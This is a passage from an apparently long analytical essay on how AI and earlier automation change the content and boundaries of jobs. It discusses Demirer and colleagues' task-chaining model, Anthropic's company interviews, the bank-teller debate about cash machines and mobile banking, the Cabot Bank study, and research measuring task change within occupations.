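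A chain saves checking but fails more often, because AI has to get every step right. The worker repeats the attempt until it succeeds, so

Expected time for a chain = time to prompt and check the last step ÷ (product of the success probabilities of all its steps)

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps. The times are in arbitrary units, so they could be minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected time with AI alone on this step |
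|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

When each step is considered separately, steps 1 and 2 are quicker by hand and only step 3 is quicker with AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. But if AI does all three as a chain, each attempt has a 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26%, chance of success. The worker needs 3.9 attempts on average at 4 minutes each, which takes 15.6 minutes. Because the chain is faster overall, AI does step 2 even though it usually fails at that step and a person would do the step faster.

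The calculation assumes that the worker can recognise a failure anywhere in the chain by checking the last step, and that this takes no longer than checking for failures in the last step alone. Even if checking the whole chain took 8 minutes instead of 4, the chain would take 31.2 minutes, still less than 35.4. Missed errors are a bigger problem, because a report based on the wrong data can look good. A worker who accepted it would save time but leave the company with a faulty report.

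The order of the steps also affects how much of the work AI does. In another example from the paper, AI is fairly reliable at two steps and poor at the other two. If the steps alternate, the fastest plan is to do all four by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two reliable steps are next to each other, AI does both as a chain and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. AI does half of the steps in the second case and none in the first, although the share of exposed steps is 50% in both. An earlier version of the paper, by Demirer and colleagues, compares lecturing with tutoring. Lecturers do much of their AI-suited work in consecutive steps while preparing, whereas tutors do it between exchanges with a student.

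Demirer and colleagues construct a fragmentation index to measure how scattered the suitable steps are. If every check takes the same time and no step is quicker by hand than a check, the order of the steps affects the index only through the sum of the products of neighbouring steps' success probabilities. A higher sum means less fragmentation. With probabilities of 70%, 30%, 70% and 30%, the sum is 0.63. Putting the two 70% steps first raises it to 0.79.

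They tested three predictions using O*NET tasks, people's ratings of which tasks AI could speed up, and records of how people used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. O*NET does not record the order of tasks, so they had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. They repeated the tests on 13,482 steps from business processes such as procurement, listed by practitioners in the order they perform them. In both datasets, the steps that AI performed occurred in consecutive runs far more often than expected by chance. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to perform the step where it also performed the adjacent ones. Among workflows with the same share of steps that AI could speed up, AI did a smaller share of the work when those steps were more scattered.

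Neighbouring steps are often alike, so AI might do both without chaining. Comparing similar steps in different workflows partly addresses this, but some groups of workers may simply use AI for more of their work. The evidence from business processes is also limited, because Demirer and colleagues could match only 4% of the steps to recorded AI use, compared with 13% of O*NET tasks. They had to treat all recorded use as AI execution, whether or not a person checked the step. The results are consistent with chaining, but nobody observed a worker handing over several steps and checking only the last.

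The tests also leave out job boundaries, because Demirer and colleagues think firms have not yet had time to redraw them. In the theoretical part of the paper, employers pay workers for all the skills in their job, whichever one they are using at the moment. Each job costs

Wage bill = total skill required × (time on the job's tasks + time on the handover)

This explains why professors wipe their own boards. A cleaner's time is cheaper, but finding a cleaner in the middle of a lecture would take longer than wiping the board.

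In the paper's example, making a product involves three tasks, which have skill requirements of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. Handing over the work takes 3 hours after the first task and half an hour after the second. Making each task a separate job costs 18.5. The cheapest arrangement combines the first two tasks in one job and costs 18, because it avoids paying a highly skilled worker for the long handover.

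Extending the example shows how AI could first split a job and then, as it improves, merge it again. If AI reduces the skill needed for the first task from 3 to 1, three separate jobs become the cheapest arrangement, at 10.5 against 11 for merging the first two tasks, because the long handover now takes up the time of a lower-paid worker. If AI also cuts the time on that task from an hour to 15 minutes, merging the first two tasks becomes cheapest again, at 9.5 against 9.75 for separate jobs.

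### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

Workers may fare quite differently even when the boundary between jobs moves in the same direction. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), Autor and Thompson (2025) extended the task approach by separating tasks that require expertise from those that don't. In their account, removing a job's easy tasks and removing its hard ones have opposite effects on pay and on who can enter the job.

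Suppose AI takes over a paralegal's filing and routine letters. The remaining tasks are harder on average, so fewer people can do the job well, and those who can are worth more to an employer. Pay rises, but the job becomes harder to get into. If AI takes over the difficult legal research instead, more people can do the remaining tasks, so pay falls and the job becomes easier to get into. Similarly, a taxi driver with a navigation app no longer has to memorise a city's streets, so more people can drive a taxi.

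Two jobs can therefore lose the same number of hours to AI while their pay moves in opposite directions. The same task can also be easy in one job and hard in another. Proofreading might be one of a lawyer's easier tasks but the hardest part of a typist's job, so a tool that does it could raise the lawyer's pay and lower the typist's.

Gans agrees about the effect of losing a job's hardest task but disagrees about the effect of losing an easy one. In his model, pay depends on a job's most expert task as long as the market prices of expertise stay the same. A paralegal who stopped filing would therefore spend more of the week on expert work for the same hourly wage. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans adds that when firms recombine the remaining tasks, a skill that had no effect on pay before AI can become what mainly determines it.

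### Interviews at 58 companies

Some employers have begun to redraw jobs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles. Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) reports that all the companies are American customers of Anthropic, and that the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy. The interviews can show what kinds of reorganisation occur, but not how common each kind is. They also leave out companies that tried Claude and gave it up.

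*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes a company that decided to do without junior analysts because its executives could now query databases themselves with AI. The decision closely resembles the merger at Company A. Neely objects that writing and defending such queries teaches juniors what to question in the results. The handover calculation leaves out the loss of this training, which the company would notice only later, when it needed experienced analysts. A law firm in the study tried to preserve such training by having junior and senior lawyers review AI's first drafts together, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026).

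Workers also took on tasks from outside their occupations. Huxiu mentions a former airport operations manager who built software for tracking vehicles, and a quality inspector at a chemical plant who had no programming experience but wrote a program to monitor filtration. But the operations director of a large law firm dropped a plan to build a recruitment dashboard after working out the costs. A comparison based only on the hours needed to write such software would leave out the work of maintaining it.

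AI sometimes made coordination harder. Some heavy users sent colleagues long AI-generated documents, including seven pages of instructions for an IT team, which people in the study called "Claude grenades". Huxiu says the sender might spend a few seconds on a message that takes the recipient more than ten minutes to understand. In that case AI makes handovers more time-consuming, which favours merging jobs. Gans considers the opposite case, in which AI reduces context loss.

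Two-thirds of the companies said that AI had led them to hire less, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Neely adds that one company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90% after giving the checking to an AI agent. The agent compared documents with fixed approval rules, so the reviewer's job looks like a weak bundle. Nine companies cut back on outsourced work such as software development and customer service, according to Huxiu. A company that outsources a task has already handed it over once and has presumably found a way to specify it, so outsourced tasks may be among the easiest to give to AI.

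The Czech site AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the nearly 300 uses of AI covered in the interviews. It reports that AI was beneficial where someone had to change how the company organised its work, while tools that fitted existing routines mostly brought almost no benefit. However, companies may reorganise only around tools that already look promising, which would produce the same pattern. An experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Demirer and colleagues, provides better evidence. It gave start-ups the same AI tools and training but varied what the founders learned about reorganising production. The results support the view that technology brings benefits mainly when the organisation changes too.

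This is consistent with Gans's result that moving a boundary saves little, because his result concerns only small adjustments that leave the number of jobs unchanged. A company that stops employing junior analysts removes a job from the line, and Gans does not claim that such a change saves little.

### What would count against each theory

Under most of these theories, jobs can become either broader or narrower, so neither outcome alone would refute them. Demirer and colleagues say their theory explains what determines the breadth of jobs but does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. A useful test would measure the causes of a change in breadth separately from the change itself.

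To test the trade-off between specialisation and coordination, a researcher could time the specialist, the generalist and the handover before and after AI arrives. If employers often merged jobs where the specialist still saved more time than the handover took, after allowing for wages, that would count against the theory. A small company might merge jobs anyway if it no longer had enough work to keep an analyst busy, so the test would work best in large firms.

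An employer could test Gans's claim about context directly by giving some teams, but not others, a tool that only summarises work for the next person. If job boundaries stayed the same in both groups, that would be evidence against him, though weak evidence if the trial was short, because by his account employers lose little by waiting to redraw them. Finding that small changes in boundaries regularly produced large savings would be stronger evidence against him.

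Garicano and colleagues' theory would be in doubt if the cost of separating tasks, measured in advance, did not help predict which jobs AI narrows. Suppose researchers rated radiology a strong bundle, and hospitals then let AI read most scans alone while radiologists kept only the conversations and hard cases. Either the rating or the theory would be wrong. If researchers then relabelled radiology a weak bundle to fit the result, the theory would no longer predict anything.

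Testing the chaining model requires records of individual workflows, with the time of each step and each check. If workers checked AI's output after every step, even when several AI steps came in a row, there would be no chains and no saving from them. Comparing how the same worker does the same step in different sequences, using the same records, could also show whether a step goes to AI more often because of the steps around it.

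Researchers could test Autor and Thompson's account against Gans's by comparing hourly pay before and after jobs lost easy tasks but kept the same hardest task, at a time when the market price of expertise was steady. Autor and Thompson would expect pay to rise and fewer people to qualify, and Gans would expect pay to stay the same. A rise in pay after jobs lost their hardest tasks would be hard to explain under either account, unless demand for the work had also grown.

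## Bank tellers, cash machines and mobile banking

Economists who doubt that machines will end most jobs often cite the bank teller. The first American cash machine opened in 1969. By 2010 the country had about 400,000 of them, but it also had slightly more tellers than in 1980. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gave an explanation that many later writers have repeated. It has five steps:

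1. Cash machines took over cash handling.
2. Branches therefore needed fewer tellers. In the average urban market, the number per branch fell from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004.
3. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The number in urban areas rose by 43%.
4. The remaining tellers did less cash handling and more selling and looking after customers.
5. So automating a task can reshape a job without ending it.

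Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, puts the number of tellers at 500,000 in 1980 and about 550,000 in 2010, a rise of only 10% in 30 years. Over that period, tellers became a smaller share of American workers. Autor accepts Bessen's account but warns against treating it as typical.

### Counting tellers and branches

Cash machines reduced the hours tellers spent handling cash, but more slowly than the usual story suggests. Wharton Magazine's *Retail Banking's Hard Sell* describes research from the late 1990s on 200 bank branches by the management scholar Larry Hunter. Customers usually made less than half of a branch's deposits by machine, and sometimes only a quarter. Tellers still count the cash in their drawers at the start and end of each shift, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*.

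Bessen's two urban figures imply that the number of tellers fell by 7% between 1988 and 2004, rather than staying stable. For every 100 urban branches with 20 tellers each in 1988, there would be 143 branches with 13 tellers each in 2004, so the total would fall from 2,000 to 1,859. The original branches would lose 700 jobs and the new ones would add 559. The number of branches would have had to grow by 54%, instead of 43%, to keep the number of tellers level. In remarks quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, Bessen gives the starting figure as about 21 tellers per branch, which would make the fall 11%.

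The national total could still rise, partly because it covers different years. Autor's figures run from 1980 to 2010, and Bessen's urban ones only from 1988 to 2004. Bessen (2016) notes in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* that total bank employment surged until the early 1980s, fell through the 1990s and then grew again. FRED's official series *Employed full time* shows full-time tellers rising from 301,000 in 2004 to 332,000 in 2010, a 10% increase that would more than cancel a 7% fall.

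The national total also includes tellers outside cities and at credit unions. Without a breakdown by place and year, nobody can say how much each difference contributes. But Bessen's own figures imply that new urban branches did not replace all the urban jobs the machines removed, and the national rise does not show otherwise.

The fall in tellers per branch is also weaker evidence about cash machines than it looks. If banks had spread the same 2,000 tellers over 143 branches without installing any machines, each branch would have had 14.

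### How much demand has to grow

The same arithmetic applies to any job. If a machine cuts the labour needed for each unit of output by a fraction f, the number of workers stays level only if

Growth in output = 1 ÷ (1 − f) − 1

For tellers, f was 0.35, which gives the 54%. The required growth in output rises steeply as machines save more labour, to a doubling if they save half and a tenfold increase if they save 90%.

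Whether output grows that much depends on how far the price falls and how customers respond. Economists call the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price the elasticity of demand. Saving labour lowers the price only in proportion to labour's share of the costs. So for a small improvement, employment rises if

Elasticity of demand × the workers' share of costs > 1

This assumes that the machine is free and that the employer passes the whole saving on to customers. If either assumption fails, demand has to be even stronger.

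Suppose tellers account for a third of the cost of running a branch. Employing 35% fewer tellers per branch then makes a branch about 12% cheaper to run, and banks would have to open 54% more branches in response to keep the total number of tellers the same. Each 1% cut in cost would have to lead to roughly 3.5% more branches. That is a large response, but it is more plausible for branches than for banking as a whole, because a bank that opens a branch can take customers from its rivals. Bessen says that banks were competing for market share.

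In VoxEU's *Automation and jobs*, Bessen argues that demand for a product can respond strongly to lower prices at first, then weakly once people have most of what they want, as happened with clothes. In that case, the same kind of automation first adds jobs and later removes them, so a rise in employment during a technology's first few decades doesn't reliably predict employment in the next few.

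### Cheaper branches or looser laws

Banks may have opened more branches because of deregulation. According to the blog Conversable Economist, many states relaxed their rules in the 1980s and 1990s, allowing banks to open more branches within and across state lines. Autor also mentions deregulation, and Bessen himself, in remarks quoted by the Acton Institute, says it was part of the reason banks wanted more branches.

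The effect on teller jobs depends on how many of the 43 new branches would have opened without cash machines. If none would have opened, the 100 urban branches would have kept their 2,000 tellers, and the machines reduced teller jobs by 7%. If all 43 would have opened, with 20 tellers each, there would have been 2,860 tellers, and the machines reduced teller jobs by 35%. If half would have opened, the reduction is 23%.

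Cash machines did not increase the number of urban tellers in any of these cases. They could have done so only if the number would have fallen without them, for instance because banks could no longer afford to keep their branches open. That is possible, but it is not part of the usual argument.

The two causes may also have depended on each other. Banks could open more branches in response to lower costs only where the law allowed it, and they had more reason to use that permission when branches were cheap. Comparing two dates cannot separate these effects. A better test would use the different times at which states changed their rules, and compare banks in the same state that installed machines early with those that installed them late.

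### Did tellers become salespeople?

The argument's only claim about tellers' tasks is that they moved from handling cash to selling, and this claim has the least evidence. Bessen describes tellers as joining a "relationship banking team" that sold profitable services, especially to small businesses, but he gives no figures for the hours they spent on this.

Hunter's research suggests a different arrangement at one bank, whose branches had both salespeople and tellers. The salespeople earned incentives for selling investments and loans, while the bank wanted tellers to feel loyal to their branch and colleagues. The two jobs did not overlap, and the bank did not expect them to. A branch could therefore sell more without its tellers doing any more selling.

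Other banks seem to have chosen differently. Knowledge at Wharton's *Reshaping the Future of Banking* describes a bank called National that redesigned its branches so that customers would use machines for routine transactions and staff would have more time for activities likely to lead to sales. The article adds that success would depend on significant changes in key jobs, so it is better evidence of the bank's plan than of what its tellers ended up doing. *It's Not Just the ATMs* (Hunter, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2001) used interviews from 1997 to 1999 at two American banks, which followed different strategies for their lower-skill jobs, with different effects on tellers.

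Official descriptions of the job are not much help, because neither of the two cited here gives the time tellers spend on each task. A list of teller tasks published by Arizona State University includes explaining, promoting or selling products, as well as ordering cash and taking bill payments. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that tellers may recommend a loan or a savings product but refer interested customers to other staff.

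Kiernan's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* provides more recent evidence from job adverts between 2010 and 2024. Adverts for tellers fell by almost two-thirds, while two newer titles appeared, "universal banker" and "relationship banker". Employers expect these bankers to know about lending and to sell products, which they generally did not expect of tellers. If that is right, much of the selling moved to a different job, and the traditional teller's mix of tasks may have changed less than Bessen suggests.

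The new titles also make tellers harder to count. If a bank gives a teller wider duties and calls her a universal banker, her job may have changed in the way Bessen describes, but official figures could show one fewer teller.

### The fall in teller numbers

In March 2026 the writer David Oks replied to this argument in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. He accepts that tellers survived the cash machine but argues that mobile banking later displaced them. He begins with a remark by the US vice president, J. D. Vance, that technology more often makes people productive than replaces them.

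Teller numbers have certainly fallen since Bessen's and Autor's figures end.

| Year | All tellers | Full-time tellers only |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | – | 274,000 |
| 2006 | 608,000 | 308,000 |
| 2007 | – | 342,000 |
| 2010 | 560,000 | 332,000 |
| 2016 | about 504,000 | 235,000 |
| 2023 | 341,000 | 163,000 |
| 2025 | 339,000 | 183,000 |

The total number of tellers fell by 39% between 2010 and 2025. In the late 2000s, the official forecast was that the number would grow by 13% between 2006 and 2016, but it fell by about 17%. (The 2016 figure in the table is calculated from a later Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast of a loss of 41,800 jobs, or 8.3%.) The decline then sped up, but levelled off after 2023. The Bureau expects the number to fall another 13% by 2035, to 294,500.

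The two columns differ partly because one leaves out part-time workers, but that cannot be the whole reason. An earlier edition of *Tellers* put the part-time share at about 27% in 2010, which would leave about 409,000 full-time tellers, still 77,000 more than in the full-time series. The full-time figures come from a survey of households, whereas the Bureau's occupational estimates come from employers, and a worker and an employer may describe the same job differently. Comparing the 2010 occupational estimate with the 2025 full-time figure would show a fall of 67%, while comparing the 2010 full-time figure with the 2025 occupational estimate would show a small rise.

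The employer survey is also slow to show sudden changes. Its May 2025 estimates combine three years of responses, going back to November 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The full-time series has risen by 12% since 2023, but the rise may not mean much because the period is short and the occupation is small.

The timing fits Oks's argument. Full-time teller employment peaked in 2007, the year the first iPhone went on sale. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* explains that people can now deposit cheques by phone, which a law Congress passed in 2003 helped make possible. But the banking crisis that soon followed the peak and improvements in cash machines could also have reduced the number of tellers.

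The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects both mobile and online banking and newer machines to reduce demand for tellers. It says that the number of branches has been falling as customers move online. It also expects the machines to issue debit cards, detect counterfeit notes and let one teller serve several branches by video, which would leave tellers with only the most complex customer service. Bessen describes much the same change in the job but is more hopeful, because he is considering a period when the number of branches was growing.

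Oks's argument therefore has the same weakness as the one he is answering, because both rely heavily on what happened to employment after a machine arrived. Comparing branches whose customers started using mobile banking at different times would be more convincing.

### Losing a task or losing the visit

Mobile banking may reduce tellers' hours without changing their mix of tasks, unlike the cash machine. In a branch with 1,000 visits a week, for example, a teller might spend three minutes of each visit on cash and two on other business, which makes about 83 hours of work. If a machine takes over the cash work, about 33 hours remain, all spent on other business. If customers instead use their phones for 60% of their visits, about 33 hours also remain, but tellers still spend 60% of that time on cash, the same share as before.

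With the cash machine, a teller with time to spare can also try to sell something to the 1,000 people a week who still come into the branch, compared with only 400 under mobile banking. The tasks that were supposed to become more valuable once the machine took over handling cash, such as selling, depended on customers being there.

Mobile banking also affects demand for branches differently than cash machines did. In Bessen's argument, automation makes branches cheaper to run, so banks open more of them. A phone gives customers a substitute for the branch, so they want fewer visits even if the branch costs no more than before. Making branches cheaper might win back some of these customers, but the phone would still be more convenient.

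Still, the distinction between cash machines and mobile banking is not sharp, because withdrawing cash from a machine in a shop also saves a visit to the bank, and phones do not remove every visit. Hunter found in the late 1990s that customers tended to keep going to branches even as they adopted call centres and the web. That habit evidently weakened, but it may be why the effect on tellers took so long to appear.

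Bessen also separates automation from self-service. An airline kiosk, he says, transfers work from the ticket agent to the traveller but does not necessarily reduce the total, so he sees no reason to expect large job losses overall. Depositing a cheque by photographing it at home looks like self-service in this sense, but so does using a cash machine, which he counts as automation. The distinction matters little to the teller, who loses the work whether a machine or the customer does it.

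AI can also take over a task or remove the reason for a visit. If a law firm uses AI for drafting, its paralegals still have clients to meet. But someone who drafts a contract at home with AI may never become a client, and a survey of how the firm's paralegals use AI would not show this.

### Cabot Bank

Bessen's argument leaves open who decides what a job will contain once a machine does part of it. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied this question in two back-office departments of one of the 20 largest American banks, which they call Cabot Bank in *Upstairs, Downstairs*. Starting in 1998, they interviewed workers and managers, watched each department for about 10 hours, and obtained records of pay and productivity. In 1994 the bank had introduced a system that photographed cheques and read the amounts on them. Both departments used it, but their jobs changed in opposite directions.

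The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits. Before the change, a "proof machine operator" removed the staples from a bundle of cheques, typed in the amounts, checked the total against the deposit slip and traced any errors. By 1999 the software could read the amounts on about 57% of cheques. Managers divided the remaining work among three narrower jobs. The table's figures are from 1988 for the old job and 1998 for the new ones.

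| Job | Main task | Hourly pay (in 1998 dollars) | Workers per million cheques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof machine operator (before) | All of the tasks below | $10.03 | 67 |
| Cheque preparer | Removing staples and facing cheques the same way | $9.51 | 16 |
| Keyer | Typing amounts the software could not read | $10 plus a bonus | 15 |
| Image balancer | Finding and correcting errors | $11.00 | 22 |

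The department needed 21% fewer workers for each million cheques, but the bank was growing so quickly through acquisitions that it laid no one off. Autor and colleagues suspect that one person had previously done all the tasks because passing paper between desks took time. Once several people could see the same image, it became easier to specialise, as expected from the trade-off between specialisation and coordination.

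Upstairs, clerks dealt with the roughly 3% of cheques that needed individual attention. Some handled overdrafts, others requests to stop a payment, and others compared signatures. A single cheque could require all three, in which case each clerk had to find the same piece of paper in a large box. When managers asked the clerks what would improve their jobs, they generally agreed that the work should be divided by customer instead of by type of problem. Each clerk then learned to handle every kind of problem for a block of accounts, which took 80 hours of training.

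Average pay upstairs rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour, adjusted for inflation, but the better jobs may have gone to a different kind of worker. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports that the department began to favour applicants with at least some college education, and that nearly all of the positions it eliminated had belonged to high-school graduates.

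Autor and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much doing one task helps a clerk do another. A clerk who sees a request to stop a payment can anticipate a mistaken overdraft charge on the same account, whereas removing staples doesn't help anyone find an error in a deposit. But managers also had a choice. The vice-president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs", and some other banks kept their specialised clerks after installing the same kind of system. The researchers could not yet tell whether competition would eventually favour one arrangement.

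The upstairs department needed 650 workers to deal with 65,000 problem cheques a day before the reorganisation, 530 after it, and 470 once the department had the images. Two-thirds of the reduction therefore came from reorganising the jobs, before the new technology arrived. Comparing only the first and last figures would attribute the whole 28% reduction to the technology. However, managers had designed the new jobs with the images in mind, and might not have reorganised the work without them.

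The upstairs figures also show how a department's totals can hide changes in individual jobs. A manager estimated that 424 clerks had handled overdrafts, 98 had handled stopped payments, 98 had checked signatures and 30 had moved boxes. Suppose the new clerks divided their time among the first three tasks in the same proportions. Someone who had handled only overdrafts would then spend about 32% of their time on new tasks, and someone who had checked only signatures about 84%. Yet apart from moving boxes, the department as a whole would divide its time among the tasks as before.

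## How much past change happened inside occupations

The bank teller is a single occupation, and it became a famous example only after the number of tellers had held up for decades. To find out how jobs usually change, researchers have compared the tasks of a whole workforce at two dates. They then ask how much of the difference came from people moving between occupations and how much from changes within occupations.

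### Splitting the change in two

Suppose an economy has two occupations, clerks and advisers. At the start, half of all workers are clerks, who spend 60% of their hours on routine tasks. Advisers spend 20%, so the average across all workers is 40%. Twenty years later, 30% of workers are clerks. Clerks now spend 40% of their hours on routine tasks and advisers spend 10%, so the average has fallen to 19%.

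Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2019), in *The Evolution of Work in the United States*, the manuscript of a paper that appeared in a journal in 2020, split such changes as follows:

Within part = the sum, over all occupations, of starting employment share × change in task share

Between part = the sum, over all occupations, of change in employment share × final task share

| Occupation | Share of workers | Routine share of hours | Within part (points) | Between part (points) |
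|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50% → 30% | 60% → 40% | 0.5 × −20 = −10 | −0.2 × 40 = −8 |
| Advisers | 50% → 70% | 20% → 10% | 0.5 × −10 = −5 | 0.2 × 10 = +2 |
| Both | 100% | 40% → 19% | −15 | −6 |

The two parts add up to the full fall of 21 points, and 71% of it happened within occupations. A researcher could equally well use final employment shares for the within part and starting task shares for the between part, which would make the split −13 and −8 and lower the within share to 62%. A researcher who kept using each occupation's original description would find only the 8-point fall between occupations and miss the 13-point fall within them.

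The split also depends on how finely statisticians divide occupations. If they put clerks and advisers in one category, all 21 points would count as change within occupations. The formula uses shares of employment, so it would show no change if every occupation lost half its workers and kept its tasks.

An occupation's mix of tasks can change even if no worker's job does. Clerks could do less routine work on average because each clerk's tasks changed, or because employers replaced the clerks who did the most routine work with clerks hired for other tasks.

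### Asking West German workers

The first influential evidence on change within occupations came from West Germany. In *Technical change, job tasks, and rising educational demands*, Spitz-Oener (2006) used four surveys between 1979 and 1999 that asked workers which activities their jobs involved. She sorted the activities into five categories, including routine cognitive tasks such as bookkeeping and nonroutine interactive tasks such as negotiating. A worker's score in a category was the percentage of that category's activities that the worker performed.

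In Spitz-Oener's data, work shifted from routine activities towards analytic and interactive ones. According to Atalay and colleagues, nearly all of that shift happened within occupations. It was largest in the occupations that were computerising fastest. Spitz-Oener estimated that changes in the content of occupations accounted for about 36% of the rise in the workforce's education level.

Her scores count activities, not hours, so they miss changes in how workers divided their time among the activities they kept. Each survey also questioned a new sample of people, so nobody could tell whether individual workers had changed what they did.

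The questionnaire changed too. Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann (2013), in *Changes in workplace tasks in Germany*, report that the 1979 survey listed up to 121 activities and the one 20 years later only 13. A single later item, manufacturing goods, covered more than 30 of the original items, including "spinning, weaving, knitting". Even for items that looked comparable, some changes were implausibly large. The share of workers who said they gave advice rose from 17% to 54% between the 1991/92 and 1998/99 surveys.

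Errors caused by changes in survey questions are a serious problem for the within share in particular, because they make occupations seem to change more than they did. If a reworded question raises everyone's score by 10 points, the formula assigns all 10 points to the within part, since nobody has moved to another occupation.

Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann grouped the activities in three different ways and reached different conclusions about how work had changed. They also describe a follow-up by Antonczyk and colleagues, who copied Spitz-Oener's method as closely as they could for 1999 to 2006. Unlike what the earlier trend would suggest, the follow-up found that routine cognitive tasks increased and interactive tasks stayed level. German occupations probably changed a good deal from within, but the surveys can't reliably show exactly how much.

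### Fifty years of newspaper adverts

The United States had no comparable survey, so Atalay and colleagues collected 7.8 million job adverts from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*. They counted words associated with Spitz-Oener's five kinds of task. Between 1950 and 2000, words for nonroutine analytic tasks rose from 2.9 to 5.5 per 1,000 words of advert text, and words for interactive tasks rose from 5.0 to 7.1. Words for routine cognitive tasks fell from 2.0 to 0.9, and words for routine manual tasks almost vanished.

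Overall, 88% of the change took place within job titles. The share was also 88% within official occupations, which are broader, so coarse categories alone do not explain the result.

But the 88% is a total for half a century, and the two halves of the period look quite different. Adding up the paper's figures for each decade gives the following changes, in mentions per 1,000 words:

| Kind of task | Period | Total change | Within job titles | Between job titles |
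|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | 1950–1980 | +1.06 | +0.20 | +0.86 |
| | 1980–2000 | +1.56 | +1.96 | −0.40 |
| Nonroutine interactive | 1950–1980 | +0.51 | −0.17 | +0.68 |
| | 1980–2000 | +1.60 | +1.94 | −0.34 |
| Routine cognitive | 1950–1980 | −1.11 | −0.93 | −0.17 |
| | 1980–2000 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.02 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Until 1980, analytic and interactive work grew mainly because employment moved towards job titles that involved more of it. After 1980, most of the growth came from changes within job titles. The margins of error for single decades are wide, especially in the 1990s, but the contrast between the two periods is large. It is weaker when jobs are grouped by official occupation. Change within occupations accounts for 55% of the growth in analytic work before 1980, compared with 19% for change within job titles. A good part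 of the apparent change inside occupations in that period was therefore a change in their mix of job titles.

Nearly all of the decline in routine cognitive tasks had happened by 1980, before most offices had a personal computer, so computers alone can't easily explain it.

Some job titles changed a lot and others hardly at all. In adverts for cashiers, routine cognitive words fell from 4.3 per 1,000 in the 1950s to 1.4 in the 1990s, while interactive words nearly doubled. Machinists' adverts changed little until computer-controlled machine tools spread. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, their routine manual words fell from 5.5 to 3.4 per 1,000 and their analytic words rose from 3.8 to 6.6. Adverts for estate agents used interactive words about as often in the 1990s as in the 1950s.

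Job adverts describe what employers want from new recruits, which may differ from the work the recruits end up doing. Employers may also stop mentioning a task because everyone takes it for granted. If they all started asking for "communication" because it had become fashionable, the formula would again show a change within every title. Atalay and colleagues acknowledge that a trend in how employers describe jobs would affect their results. They found no marked trend in the length of adverts. Most of the change still occurred within titles when they measured each task as a share of all task words, but neither check rules out changes in which tasks it is fashionable to mention.

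Adverts also cover only the jobs that employers are trying to fill. To allow for this, the researchers estimated the content of existing jobs from earlier years' adverts, and change within occupations still made up more than four-fifths of the total. They could do less about titles that disappeared, because the formula requires a final task share for every title and these had none. Nearly 40% of the titles that were the most common in their occupation in the 1950s were gone by the 1990s.

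More recently, Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) compared job characteristics in the United States in 2005 and 2015, and also found that most of the change happened within occupations.

### New job titles since 1940

Occupations can also change by acquiring new specialities. Autor, Chin and colleagues traced these in *New Frontiers* (2024) through the index that US Census Bureau staff use to classify the job titles people write on their forms. The index lists about 30,000 titles, and staff add a new one when enough people write it in. The researchers compared successive editions from 1930 to 2018 and discarded titles that only reworded old ones. The new titles include "Airplane designer" in 1950, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010.

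"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60% of Americans working in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its occupation index since 1940. The figure was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers. From 1940 to 1980, a lot of new work appeared in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then, it has appeared mainly in well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

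The 60% is an estimate because the Bureau doesn't report how many people hold each title. If an occupation has 100 titles and 60 of them are new, the method assumes that 60% of its workers hold a new one. But 40 of those new titles could be specialities with only a handful of workers each. Autor and colleagues checked the assumption against the full 1940 census records, which include the job titles people wrote. Occupations with more new titles had more workers in those titles, but the number of workers rose less than proportionally.

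A new title also doesn't always mean a new task. Restaurants employed people to look after the wine long before 2010, but the index recorded sommeliers only once there were enough of them. The Bureau doesn't systematically remove titles that fall out of use, so the index can't show how much old work has disappeared. The 60% therefore measures gross additions and doesn't capture what people with older titles now do.

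This 60% isn't directly comparable with the 88% from the adverts, because the 60% is a share of workers and the 88% is a share of change. The two studies also define the boundaries between jobs differently. When an electrician starts specialising in solar panels under a new title, a study of official occupations counts a change within the occupation, while a study of job titles counts a move from one title to another.

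Autor and colleagues then asked where new titles come from, using the text of US patents issued since 1920. If a patent's wording resembled the tasks workers performed, they counted it as automation. If it resembled the titles in the index, which describe what an occupation produces, they counted it as augmentation. For example, they matched a patent for automatic mail processing to the tasks of mail handlers, and one for strengthening fingernails to the occupation that includes nail technicians. A patent could count as both.

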